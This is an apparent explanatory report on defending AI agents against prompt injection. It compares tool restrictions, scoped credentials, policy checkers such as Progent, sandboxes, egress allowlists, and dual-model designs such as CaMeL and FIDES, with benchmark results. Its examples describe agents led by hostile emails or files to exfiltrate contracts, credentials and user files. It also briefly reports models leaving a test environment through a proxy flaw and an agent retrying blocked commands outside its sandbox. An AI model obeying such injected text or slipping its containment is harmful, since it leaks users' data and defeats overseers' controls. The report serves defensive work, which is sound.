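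The guidance is a consensus document, and its scenarios are hypothetical. It doesn't measure how much each recommendation helps and gives little indication of which to adopt first, so a small company could work through it for months and still leave its worst path open. Starting from the map avoids this. Dana's company would begin with outgoing mail and could postpone the advice on coordinating multiple agents until it used more than one.

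The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Part of Dana's original request was to enter meetings in the calendar. Ordinary software can do that for any invitation in a standard calendar format, without a language model reading the message.

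## Restricting tools, credentials and network access

Dana's company could close most of the assistant's 12 paths without making the model better at recognising attacks. It could remove tools, limit their credentials, check each tool call against a policy and control where data can go. These restrictions remove access the job doesn't need, but they do much less against an injected instruction that misuses access the job requires, such as the ability to pay a bill.

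### Why a check outside the model holds

An agent can follow a hostile email instead of a system prompt rule against emailing contracts to outsiders, so the rule is not a privilege boundary. Microsoft, which released a set of runtime controls for agents in June 2026, describes such rules as useful but unenforceable. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also reports that putting a policy in an agent's prompt does not reliably prevent violations.

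The hostile email can change the recipient in the model's request, but not the mail server's list of permitted recipients. This protection holds only while the attacker cannot edit the list or bypass the server.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested tool restrictions on an agent running on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The model could see every function, but the kernel let the agent call only those on a fixed list. Under attack, the model tried to call unlisted functions 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call.

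Some malicious prompts look like ordinary user requests, so the model has no sign of an attack to recognise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a ready-made prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent a file of cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came in the user's own message, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Blocking access to either the file or the server would have prevented the theft in every run.

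### Fewer tools and narrower arguments

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege for agents into five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the call's arguments may contain, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. It adds that developers are tempted to grant broad access at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

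In Alhindi's experiment, restricting tools alone cut the attack success rate from 48 to 7 per cent. For each task in AgentDojo's Banking and Slack suites, the kernel allowed only the functions that the benchmark's own solution uses. When there was no attack, the agent completed 58 per cent of tasks with the restriction and 68 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function it could see but not use, so hiding those functions might prevent some of these failures.

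Every attack that still worked used only functions that the user's task needed. About half paid the attacker through the payment function that the task needed to pay a bill. In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call that the attacker's goal required. The kernel then stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73 per cent). This figure is a better measure of the restriction alone, because it doesn't include attacks that failed because the model ignored the injection.

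Both results are close to a best case. The benchmark's solution shows exactly which functions a task needs, whereas an operator usually has to grant access to functions before knowing what the user will ask. Alhindi also tested only one small model, GPT-4o mini, which is several generations old.

An operator can narrow a tool instead of removing it, for example by limiting the payment tool to known suppliers and the calendar tool to guests from inside the company. Sometimes a program without a model can replace an agent. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process invoices, each of which satisfied Meta's Rule of Two on its own. But text from a supplier's email could pass from agent to agent until it reached one that could change bank details. In 40 runs, a planted note reached that agent 23 times, and the agent changed a supplier's account in seven of them.

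Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a parser that extracted the supplier, the total and two reference numbers from each invoice. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. This worked because the team needed only those four fields. A parser can't protect Dana's morning summary in the same way, because the summary depends on the text that strangers wrote.

### Credentials that reach less

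Restricting a tool's credentials limits the damage if other checks fail. Alhindi describes an attack in which an agent followed an instruction in a public GitHub issue and copied data from private repositories into a public one. This was possible because the agent's access token covered every repository. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent could not have read the private data.

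Keeping the real credential away from the agent is safer still, because an injected instruction then can't make the agent reveal it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the web version of Claude Code does this for GitHub. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and holds a limited credential that only a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. The proxy checks the request, for instance that the agent is uploading code to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real credential.

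An injection can still get the agent to use the access it has, for example to upload harmful code to the permitted branch. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief later, but they are still valid if an injection acts within seconds of Dana's request. Their scope therefore matters more here than their lifetime. For the morning summary, the assistant's mail credential should allow reading but not sending, and should never exceed Dana's own rights.

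A credential also grants the same access regardless of what the agent has just read. Microsoft gives the example of a token for Slack, the messaging service, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. Only a check that uses the agent's recent history could distinguish the two cases.

### Progent: a policy checked at every tool call

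*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between an agent and its tools. The program follows a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted recipients or a pattern that a web address must match. The program applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent a message explaining the refusal and telling it to continue with the user's task.

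For Dana's request to summarise the overnight email and enter any meetings in the calendar, a policy might look like this.

| Tool | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Allow | Received since yesterday evening |
| Add a calendar entry | Allow | No guests |
| Search files, send mail, fetch a web address | Blocked, because no rule allows them | None |

If one of the emails asks for the latest contract, the assistant can neither find the contract nor send it.

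Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the request and the list of tools before the agent reads anything from outsiders. The organisation can add permanent rules that take priority, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount.

Some tasks need a policy that changes. If Dana asks the assistant to work through a colleague's to-do list, nobody knows which tools it will need until it has read the list. A model therefore proposes updates as the agent works, and by then it may have read hostile text. Progent deals with this by comparing the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

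A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If such a call exists, the update is an expansion and needs approval, so a fooled model can't give the agent a new permission unnoticed. Otherwise, the update takes effect automatically.

A narrowing can pass the check and still do harm. If the old policy let the assistant message anyone, hostile text could get the model to allow messages only to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept the change. The attacker would gain no new permission, but the user's task would fail. A tight first policy, which the model writes from trusted text only, prevents this.

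### What Progent achieved, and in which setting

Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o running both the agent and the policies. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that utility fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent without attacks and rose from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent under attack, probably because agents returned to the user's task after a blocked call. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

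The 1.0 per cent comes from a setting that approves every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose it to represent a careless user, but it also switches off Progent's main guarantee, because it grants any permission that an attack tricks the model into requesting. The figure therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies when faced with these attacks. Keeping the first policy fixed gave 2.5 per cent. Denying all expansions did slightly better than approving them all, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced attack success to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read.

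*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The first objection is serious for anyone who approves these changes automatically, but much weaker if the system denies them or a careful person reviews them. The second applies to every system of this kind, because the checking program enforces bad rules as well as good ones.

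Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because such attacks stay within what the task allows. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of an answer either, so it would not stop the assistant from telling Dana that a supplier had new bank details.

### What the systems of 2026 add

Later systems mostly keep Progent's design but change how the rules are produced. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policy into checks on tool calls. In the Banking and Slack suites, attacks on two models succeeded in 44 to 71 per cent of cases without the checks. With the checks in place, no malicious call ran, according to the benchmark's scoring.

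But the scoring missed some harm. Injected instructions diverted payments to payees already on the user's list, and in nine Workspace cases one of the models deleted items as the attacker instructed. A rule that permits only known payees stops money from going to a stranger, but it doesn't stop money from going to the wrong payee on the list.

Such a rule can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of known payees on 20 pairs of user and injection tasks. Utility without attacks fell from 100 to 80 per cent on both models, because the list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. One task accounts for 20 points only if there are about five tasks, so the size of the drop means little. The attack had failed on both models even without the list, so the list reduced utility without improving the attack success rate.

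*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a system that draws up a plan from the user's request and compares each tool call with it. This check typically takes about six microseconds, so operators have little reason to skip it to save time. In a live trial, a current agent resisted every attack with no defence at all, so Shavit had to measure security by replaying attacks. When no attack succeeds in a live test of a recent model, the policy may have had no effect on the result.

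Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the policy separately from the model. *Sapien* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the policy would allow either the benchmark's sequence of malicious calls or a different one found by another model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a fully compromised model by inserting the malicious call directly. *Bounded Agents* also compared its own system with Progent, using hand-written policies for both. Neither system let any attack through, and their utility under attack differed by no more than two percentage points in both Banking and Workspace. The quality of the rules probably matters more than which of these systems enforces them.

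The table shows the trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving utility in each of the three systems with figures for both. It does not rank them, because they used different models and tasks.

| System | Who or what sets the limit | Attack success, without and with | Utility without attacks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | The benchmark's own solution, by tool | 48% and 7% | 68% and 58% |
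| Progent | A language model, by tool and argument | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| aiAuthZ | A fixed list of payees | 0% and 0% | 100% and 80% |

The hardest tasks for all of these systems are those in which the correct argument for a tool call comes from untrusted content. If Dana asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the account number is on the invoice, along with anything an attacker has added. *ActGov* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a benchmark with many such tasks, and describes it as particularly challenging for policy-based defences. A rule can require the account to match the supplier's record, but this only works if the company has a record that the attacker couldn't have changed.

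Shang and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business built a test in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a check on tool names would catch none of them. They trained a second model to judge each call against the policy. Compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, this cut attack success by 40 to 44 per cent and rejected fewer legitimate calls, but more than half of the successful attacks remained. An attacker may also be able to fool the second model, so it doesn't provide a privilege boundary the way Progent's fixed rules do.

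### Sandboxes for files and processes

An agent that runs commands needs another kind of limit, because one command can start others and do almost anything that the user's account can. A sandbox restricts which files a running program can access and which servers it can contact. The operating system applies these restrictions to the program and everything it starts, regardless of the command's name or apparent purpose.

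Claude Code includes such a sandbox. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder and a temporary one, and it can't reach the network until somebody approves a destination. Anthropic says each limit depends on the other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out the user's keys, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent, because the agent can work freely inside it. The time this saves users is a good argument for turning it on.

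According to Anthropic's documentation, however, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for files and web pages run outside it, as do local tool servers. Sandboxed commands can also read most of the disk, including credential files, unless the user adds restrictions. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside.

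An organisation can disable both of these fallbacks, but this makes some work harder. Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software, doesn't run in the sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it. Developers can exempt particular commands, which then run with the developer's full access. An exemption for a script in the project's folder is especially risky because the agent can edit the script and then run it.

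Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a stronger boundary. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user has selected. The isolation also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their machines. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine in real time.

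The newest code tends to be the weakest part of such systems. Anthropic found that the established isolation software it used was dependable, but its own proxy failed. In three other cases, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one, a project's settings file could start a command as soon as Claude Code opened. Alhindi mentions that in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was its only exit.

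This is the reason for using seL4, which has only about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. But the proof doesn't cover the configuration that Alhindi's prototype used, and most existing agent software can't run on seL4 without changes. Buyers of ordinary products depend on what the maker discloses. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

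### Limits on outgoing traffic

Limiting an agent's outgoing traffic helps protect private data even after an injection has succeeded, because the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. The usual method is an allowlist, which names the only destinations the agent may contact. Data can still leak if a permitted destination passes it on to somebody else.

Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the allowlist. EchoLeak similarly sent data through permitted Microsoft addresses.

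Anthropic now treats allowlisting an address as permission to use every function available there. Its repaired proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own key. The same reasoning applies to any site where strangers can have accounts. Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing all of github.com can open a route for stolen data. It also warns that the sandbox's proxy by default checks only the destination's name and can't see inside encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted site but connect to another.

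OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a blunter approach, an optional setting that OpenAI released for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, and agent mode. Users can still browse, but only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request leaves its network with private text in the address. Removing images closes the route that EchoLeak used.

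Lockdown Mode limits where data can go but does not prevent prompt injection. A stored page can still contain hostile instructions that could distort an answer. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. Each exception is worth checking, since an app that sends messages could let data out again. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives, and considers it unnecessary for most users. OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks the mode prevents or how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

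Cutting off the live web is harder for a browser agent, because its job is to use websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's alternative, Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one website. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Data from sites on the first list can reach only those on the second. Chrome also lets the model generate only known public web addresses, so an address can't carry private text.

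A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task, and it never sees the content of untrusted pages. Chrome enforces the lists in software, but a model decides whether to add a new site, much as a model writes Progent's policies. Unlike the full design, the first version kept only the list of sites where the agent may act.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, even when both appear on the same page. An agent that reads the whole page can bypass this protection if an injection gets it to copy text from one site into a form on the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet would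 also be vulnerable if an injection succeeded.

They did not demonstrate a theft in Chrome. The missing list of readable sites may explain their result, since that list is meant to hide unrelated parts of a page from the model. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

### A common standard for the checks

Most of these controls work only in a single product, so a company that uses several agents may have to write the same rule several times. The Agent Control Standard is meant to avoid this. Fogel (2026) explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that before an agent acts, the software running it calls a hook, a fixed point at which other programs can intervene. The hook passes the tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation to a separate "guardian", which can permit, refuse, change or postpone the action,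 or ask somebody about it.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to give organisations rules that they can move from one agent framework to another. It also covers logs and a running inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory. Its first public version, 0.1.0, appeared in May 2026. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found the project and sells products that use such hooks. OWASP announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation, so OWASP's name on it doesn't mean OWASP wrote it.

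Microsoft's runtime controls, the Agent Control Specification, are a different project with the same initials. The specification defines eight points at which a policy can intervene, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. Its worked example stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the organisation, which would suit Dana's company. Someone comparing products should ask which "ACS" a vendor supports.

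Neither project's announcement reports how many attacks the controls stop. A standard hook makes rules easier to install and to move between products, but someone still has to write good rules. The protection also depends on how the guardian makes decisions. A guardian that applies fixed rules can be a privilege boundary, but one that relies on a language model's judgement can make the same mistakes as the model.

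### How many organisations use such limits

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many deployments use these restrictions. The VentureBeat survey behind the 34.7 per cent figure covered only bought products for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. The makers of the products described here don't say how many customers have turned the restrictions on.

Far fewer organisations may use the strictest settings than have access to them, because these settings are often optional. Lockdown Mode and Claude Code's sandbox are both off until somebody switches them on, and Orca's data on SageMaker suggest that many people never change a default setting. It would be useful to survey organisations on whether their agents can send data to arbitrary addresses, and to check some of the answers by testing.

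### What remains of the 12 paths

The table applies each restriction separately to the office assistant, using the ranks from the earlier list of paths. Paths 1 to 3 involve sending mail, 4 to 6 fetching a web address, 7 to 9 showing an answer and 10 to 12 editing the calendar.

| Restriction | What it closes | What an injected instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail goes only to colleagues | Leaks to outsiders through paths 1–3 | Send a colleague a false request, or pass the injection to the colleague's assistant |
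| The calendar tool can only add entries, without guests | Leaks and deletions through paths 10–12 | Add false meetings |
| Credentials have Dana's rights and expire after each task | No path | Anything Dana can do, until they expire |
| A sandbox for commands | No path, because the assistant runs no commands | Everything it could do before |
| Web pages come only from stored copies | Paths 4–6 | Reach the assistant through a stored page |
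| Answers contain no images or links | Leaks through paths 7–9 | Mislead Dana |
| A policy written for the morning summary | All paths except 7 and 10 | Mislead Dana, or add false meetings |

The policy for the morning summary closes the most paths because the task needs so little access. It stops the assistant from reading shared files and web pages, which leaves email as the only source. It also stops the assistant from sending mail or fetching addresses, so an email can affect only the answer and the calendar. If the company also removes images and links from answers, private data can't get outside by either of those paths without Dana's help.

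Other requests require a much looser policy. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to find the latest contract and send it to the address in a supplier's last email. The policy now has to allow the file search and the message, and the recipient's address comes from text that an outsider wrote. Limiting recipients to known suppliers would stop the contract from going to a stranger, but the assistant could still send the wrong contract or choose the wrong supplier, and a genuine new supplier would receive nothing. The company could have Dana approve the message, or separate the model that reads the email from the one that sends the contract.

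## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts

A policy loose enough to let Dana's assistant send a contract to an address in a supplier's email also permits much of what an attacker would want. One way round this is to have a model without tools read the email and a second model, which never sees the email, use the tools. CaMeL, a strict version of this design from Google DeepMind, stopped every attack in an independent test on AgentDojo's Banking suite but completed only 38 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

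### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and calls the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. It stores every piece of untrusted text under a variable name and gives the planner only the name.

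Dana's morning summary would work like this:

1. The planner reads Dana's request and asks for the overnight mail.
2. The controller fetches the mail, stores it as MAIL and tells the planner that MAIL exists.
3. The planner asks for a summary of MAIL.
4. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY.
5. The planner tells the controller to show SUMMARY to Dana.

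An email requesting the latest contract may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't search for files or send them. The planner can do both, but it never receives the request. The quarantined model's summary is also untrusted, because it may contain the request, so the planner doesn't receive that either.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "meeting" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner. An attacker can still cause a wrong choice but can't use the answer to send the planner a new instruction.

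Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if even one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. It also fails if an attacker persuades the user to paste hostile text into a request, because the planner treats all user input as trusted.

### The attacker can still choose the address

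The dual-model design has a gap that Willison had not noticed. In Dana's contract request, the planner correctly decides to fetch the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the address, find the contract and send it. But a hostile email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The controller puts that address into the message, so the contract goes to the attacker even though the assistant took only the steps Dana asked for.

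The dual-model design protects only a program's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order), not its data flow (which values go into those actions). This rules out many attacks, because an email can't add a step to the plan, but it doesn't help when the plan already contains the step the attacker needs.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and built CaMeL to close it. CaMeL keeps the two models, but its planner writes the entire plan as a program before the assistant reads anything from outside. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example much like Dana's request, for which the program might be:

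```
email    = get_last_email(sender="the supplier")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the contract go?",
                                 email, answer_type=EmailAddress)
contract = find_file("latest supplier contract")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=contract)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which models already write well. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and makes the tool calls. It also attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value. The tag records where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

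A value computed from other values inherits their tags. The address is therefore as untrusted as the email it came from, even if it looks perfectly ordinary. When the program reaches its last line, the tags might be these:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| email | The supplier's message, from outside the company | Dana and the supplier |
| address | The quarantined model, working from the email | Dana and the supplier |
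| contract | The company's files | Dana and the legal department |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that receives the arguments with their tags and allows or denies the call. A simple policy for outgoing mail would allow only trusted recipients. The address came from an email, so the policy would deny the call unless the address was already on a list of known contacts. After a denial, the interpreter could block the message or ask Dana to approve it.

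The outcome depends a good deal on the policy. If the policy allows any known contact, a hostile email could still redirect the contract to another supplier on the list. Allowing only the contract's permitted readers would prevent that. The genuine supplier's address would pass only if the company had recorded that supplier as a permitted reader. Otherwise, Dana would have to decide.

Someone therefore has to write these policies and keep them up to date, which the DeepMind paper acknowledges is a burden. The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model on the user's own computer, and the company that provides the planner then never receives the contents of the mail.

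CaMeL detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, after the earlier steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their software lists the possible paths through the program and tests each against rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from untrusted text". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of it and writes a new program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan, but it can prevent a plan that was bound to fail from running.

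### What CaMeL stops, and how many tasks it loses

The DeepMind paper concludes that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. An independent test supports the conclusion on security, but utility fell sharply once the policies were on.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks labels. They ran CaMeL on the Banking suite with its policies off and then on. Each system attempted 16 user tasks three times. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2, and for CaMeL it counts only the attacked runs that finished.

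| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, CaMeL's margin of error is more than 20 points either way. But CaMeL again completed 18 of 48 tasks when Garby and colleagues switched to another model, MiMo-v2.5, which suggests that the policies, not the model, limited its performance. They also cite another team's test, in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21 tasks in the Slack suite.

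Turning the policies off nearly doubled utility and let through only one attack. This result may understate the policies' value, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of user and injection tasks, the attack needs an action that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no call that sends money. Writing the plan first defeats these attacks without any policy. An operator whose assistant regularly pays bills or sends files would face more attacks where the plan already contains the dangerous call.

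Writing the plan first also failed in an unexpected way. One user task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could translate any instruction in the file into the matching tool call. This let whoever wrote the file choose the tool calls, and two attacks succeeded, one with each model.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. The paper promotes its own filter, which uses less computing, and the ratios may differ for current models, but two models and a program will usually use more computing than one model.

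*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is less strict than CaMeL, to preserve more utility. It stores private data outside the agent and gives the planner a reference number and a short summary. When the planner proposes an action, a separate program carries it out only if it exactly matches what the policy approved. With the small model GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw completed 61 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 70 per cent for an undefended agent, and 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. But the summaries can contain up to 512 characters from a text field, which is ample space for an injection even though the software strips some suspicious markers. The policy therefore has to stop whatever the planner is tricked into proposing.

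### FIDES: labels without a fixed program

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It relies on information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, carries them along as a program uses the data, and blocks any flow that a policy forbids (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). CaMeL's tags are another example of this method.

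FIDES gives each item two labels. One records whether the item is trusted, and anything derived from an untrusted item is untrusted. The other lists the permitted readers. If a text combines items x and y, its readers are the people who may read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Dana and the legal department can read the contract, and Dana and the supplier can read the supplier's email. Only Dana can then read a summary of both documents.

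Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same method to agents that run shell commands, explains what happens if an action has to satisfy only one of the two. Dana could then deliberately send a file to a new reader, but only if no untrusted text had influenced the action. The contract request would still fail, because its recipient comes from the supplier's email and isn't yet a permitted reader.

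Labels alone would make an ordinary agent nearly useless, because one untrusted email makes its whole context untrusted and blocks every important action afterwards. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with variable names, as in Willison's design. It does this only for values that would change the context's label, so the planner can still see a trusted date or amount in the same record.

When the planner has to know what a hidden value contains, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES includes that form in the label because it limits how much an attacker can communicate. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice from n options at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let the planner act on a yes or no derived from an untrusted email but not on a free-text answer.

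This is enough to enter the meetings from Dana's overnight mail. The planner has the quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and guests into a fixed form, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. A hostile email could still add a false meeting, but it couldn't get the planner to send a contract.

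Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on something the agent reads during the task.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies | Steps depend on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
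| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies in every suite except Travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. It completed far fewer than an agent with no policies, partly because of the model's limitations. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the Travel tasks. Both models are now several generations old, so the gap between FIDES and an agent with no policies is probably smaller today, although a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

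Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without policies and none against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three failures for FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after reading the transcripts because the policy allowed the actions or the benchmark had misjudged the attacks. With the policies off, 21 injections succeeded even though FIDES still hid untrusted values. The guarantee therefore came from the policies, since the planner could open the hidden variables.

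The test also gave FIDES unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where attacks would appear. Dana's company would have to decide for itself whether to trust a colleague's shared file or the notes field in a supplier's record. Marking a safe source as untrusted blocks ordinary work, and marking an unsafe one as trusted lets an attack past the policy.

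### When the content decides what to do

About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks include steps that depend on content the agent reads during the task. Dana's request to work through a colleague's to-do list does too. CaMeL's planner can write alternatives in advance, such as "if the email contains an invoice, do this", but the plan can't cover unforeseen tasks. FIDES can let a quarantined model choose from a fixed list of permitted tasks, which works only if the right task is on the list.

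Randori instead lets the planner mark some untrusted values as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. The planner must do this while writing the program, before it reads anything from outside, so text in an email can't influence which values it endorses. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of 48 Banking tasks with endorsement and 26 without it. With Qwen3.7-plus, the figures were 36 and 30.

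Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori with endorsement available. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment specified in a file whose contents the attacker has replaced. Blocking the attack means refusing every payment based on an untrusted file, including the payments the user wants. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same failure, and DeepMind's researchers placed it outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

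Labels probably can't do more than this. They record where a payment instruction came from, but a genuine bill and a forged one can arrive in the same file with the same label. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the bank details already in the supplier's record.

### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Many assistants don't need the full flexibility of CaMeL or FIDES. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less, and describe six patterns for doing so. The principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

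| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action picked, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the text of a message that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about one document |
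| Dual model | A planner handles untrusted text only by variable name | Choose a value for a permitted action |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a permitted message |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that ran before the removal |

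Map-reduce suits the recruiting system that scores CVs. One model reads each CV and returns only a score, and ordinary code sorts the scores. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV might get a higher score, but the instruction can't lower a rival's score or send an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual-model and code-then-execute designs for an email and calendar assistant like Dana's.

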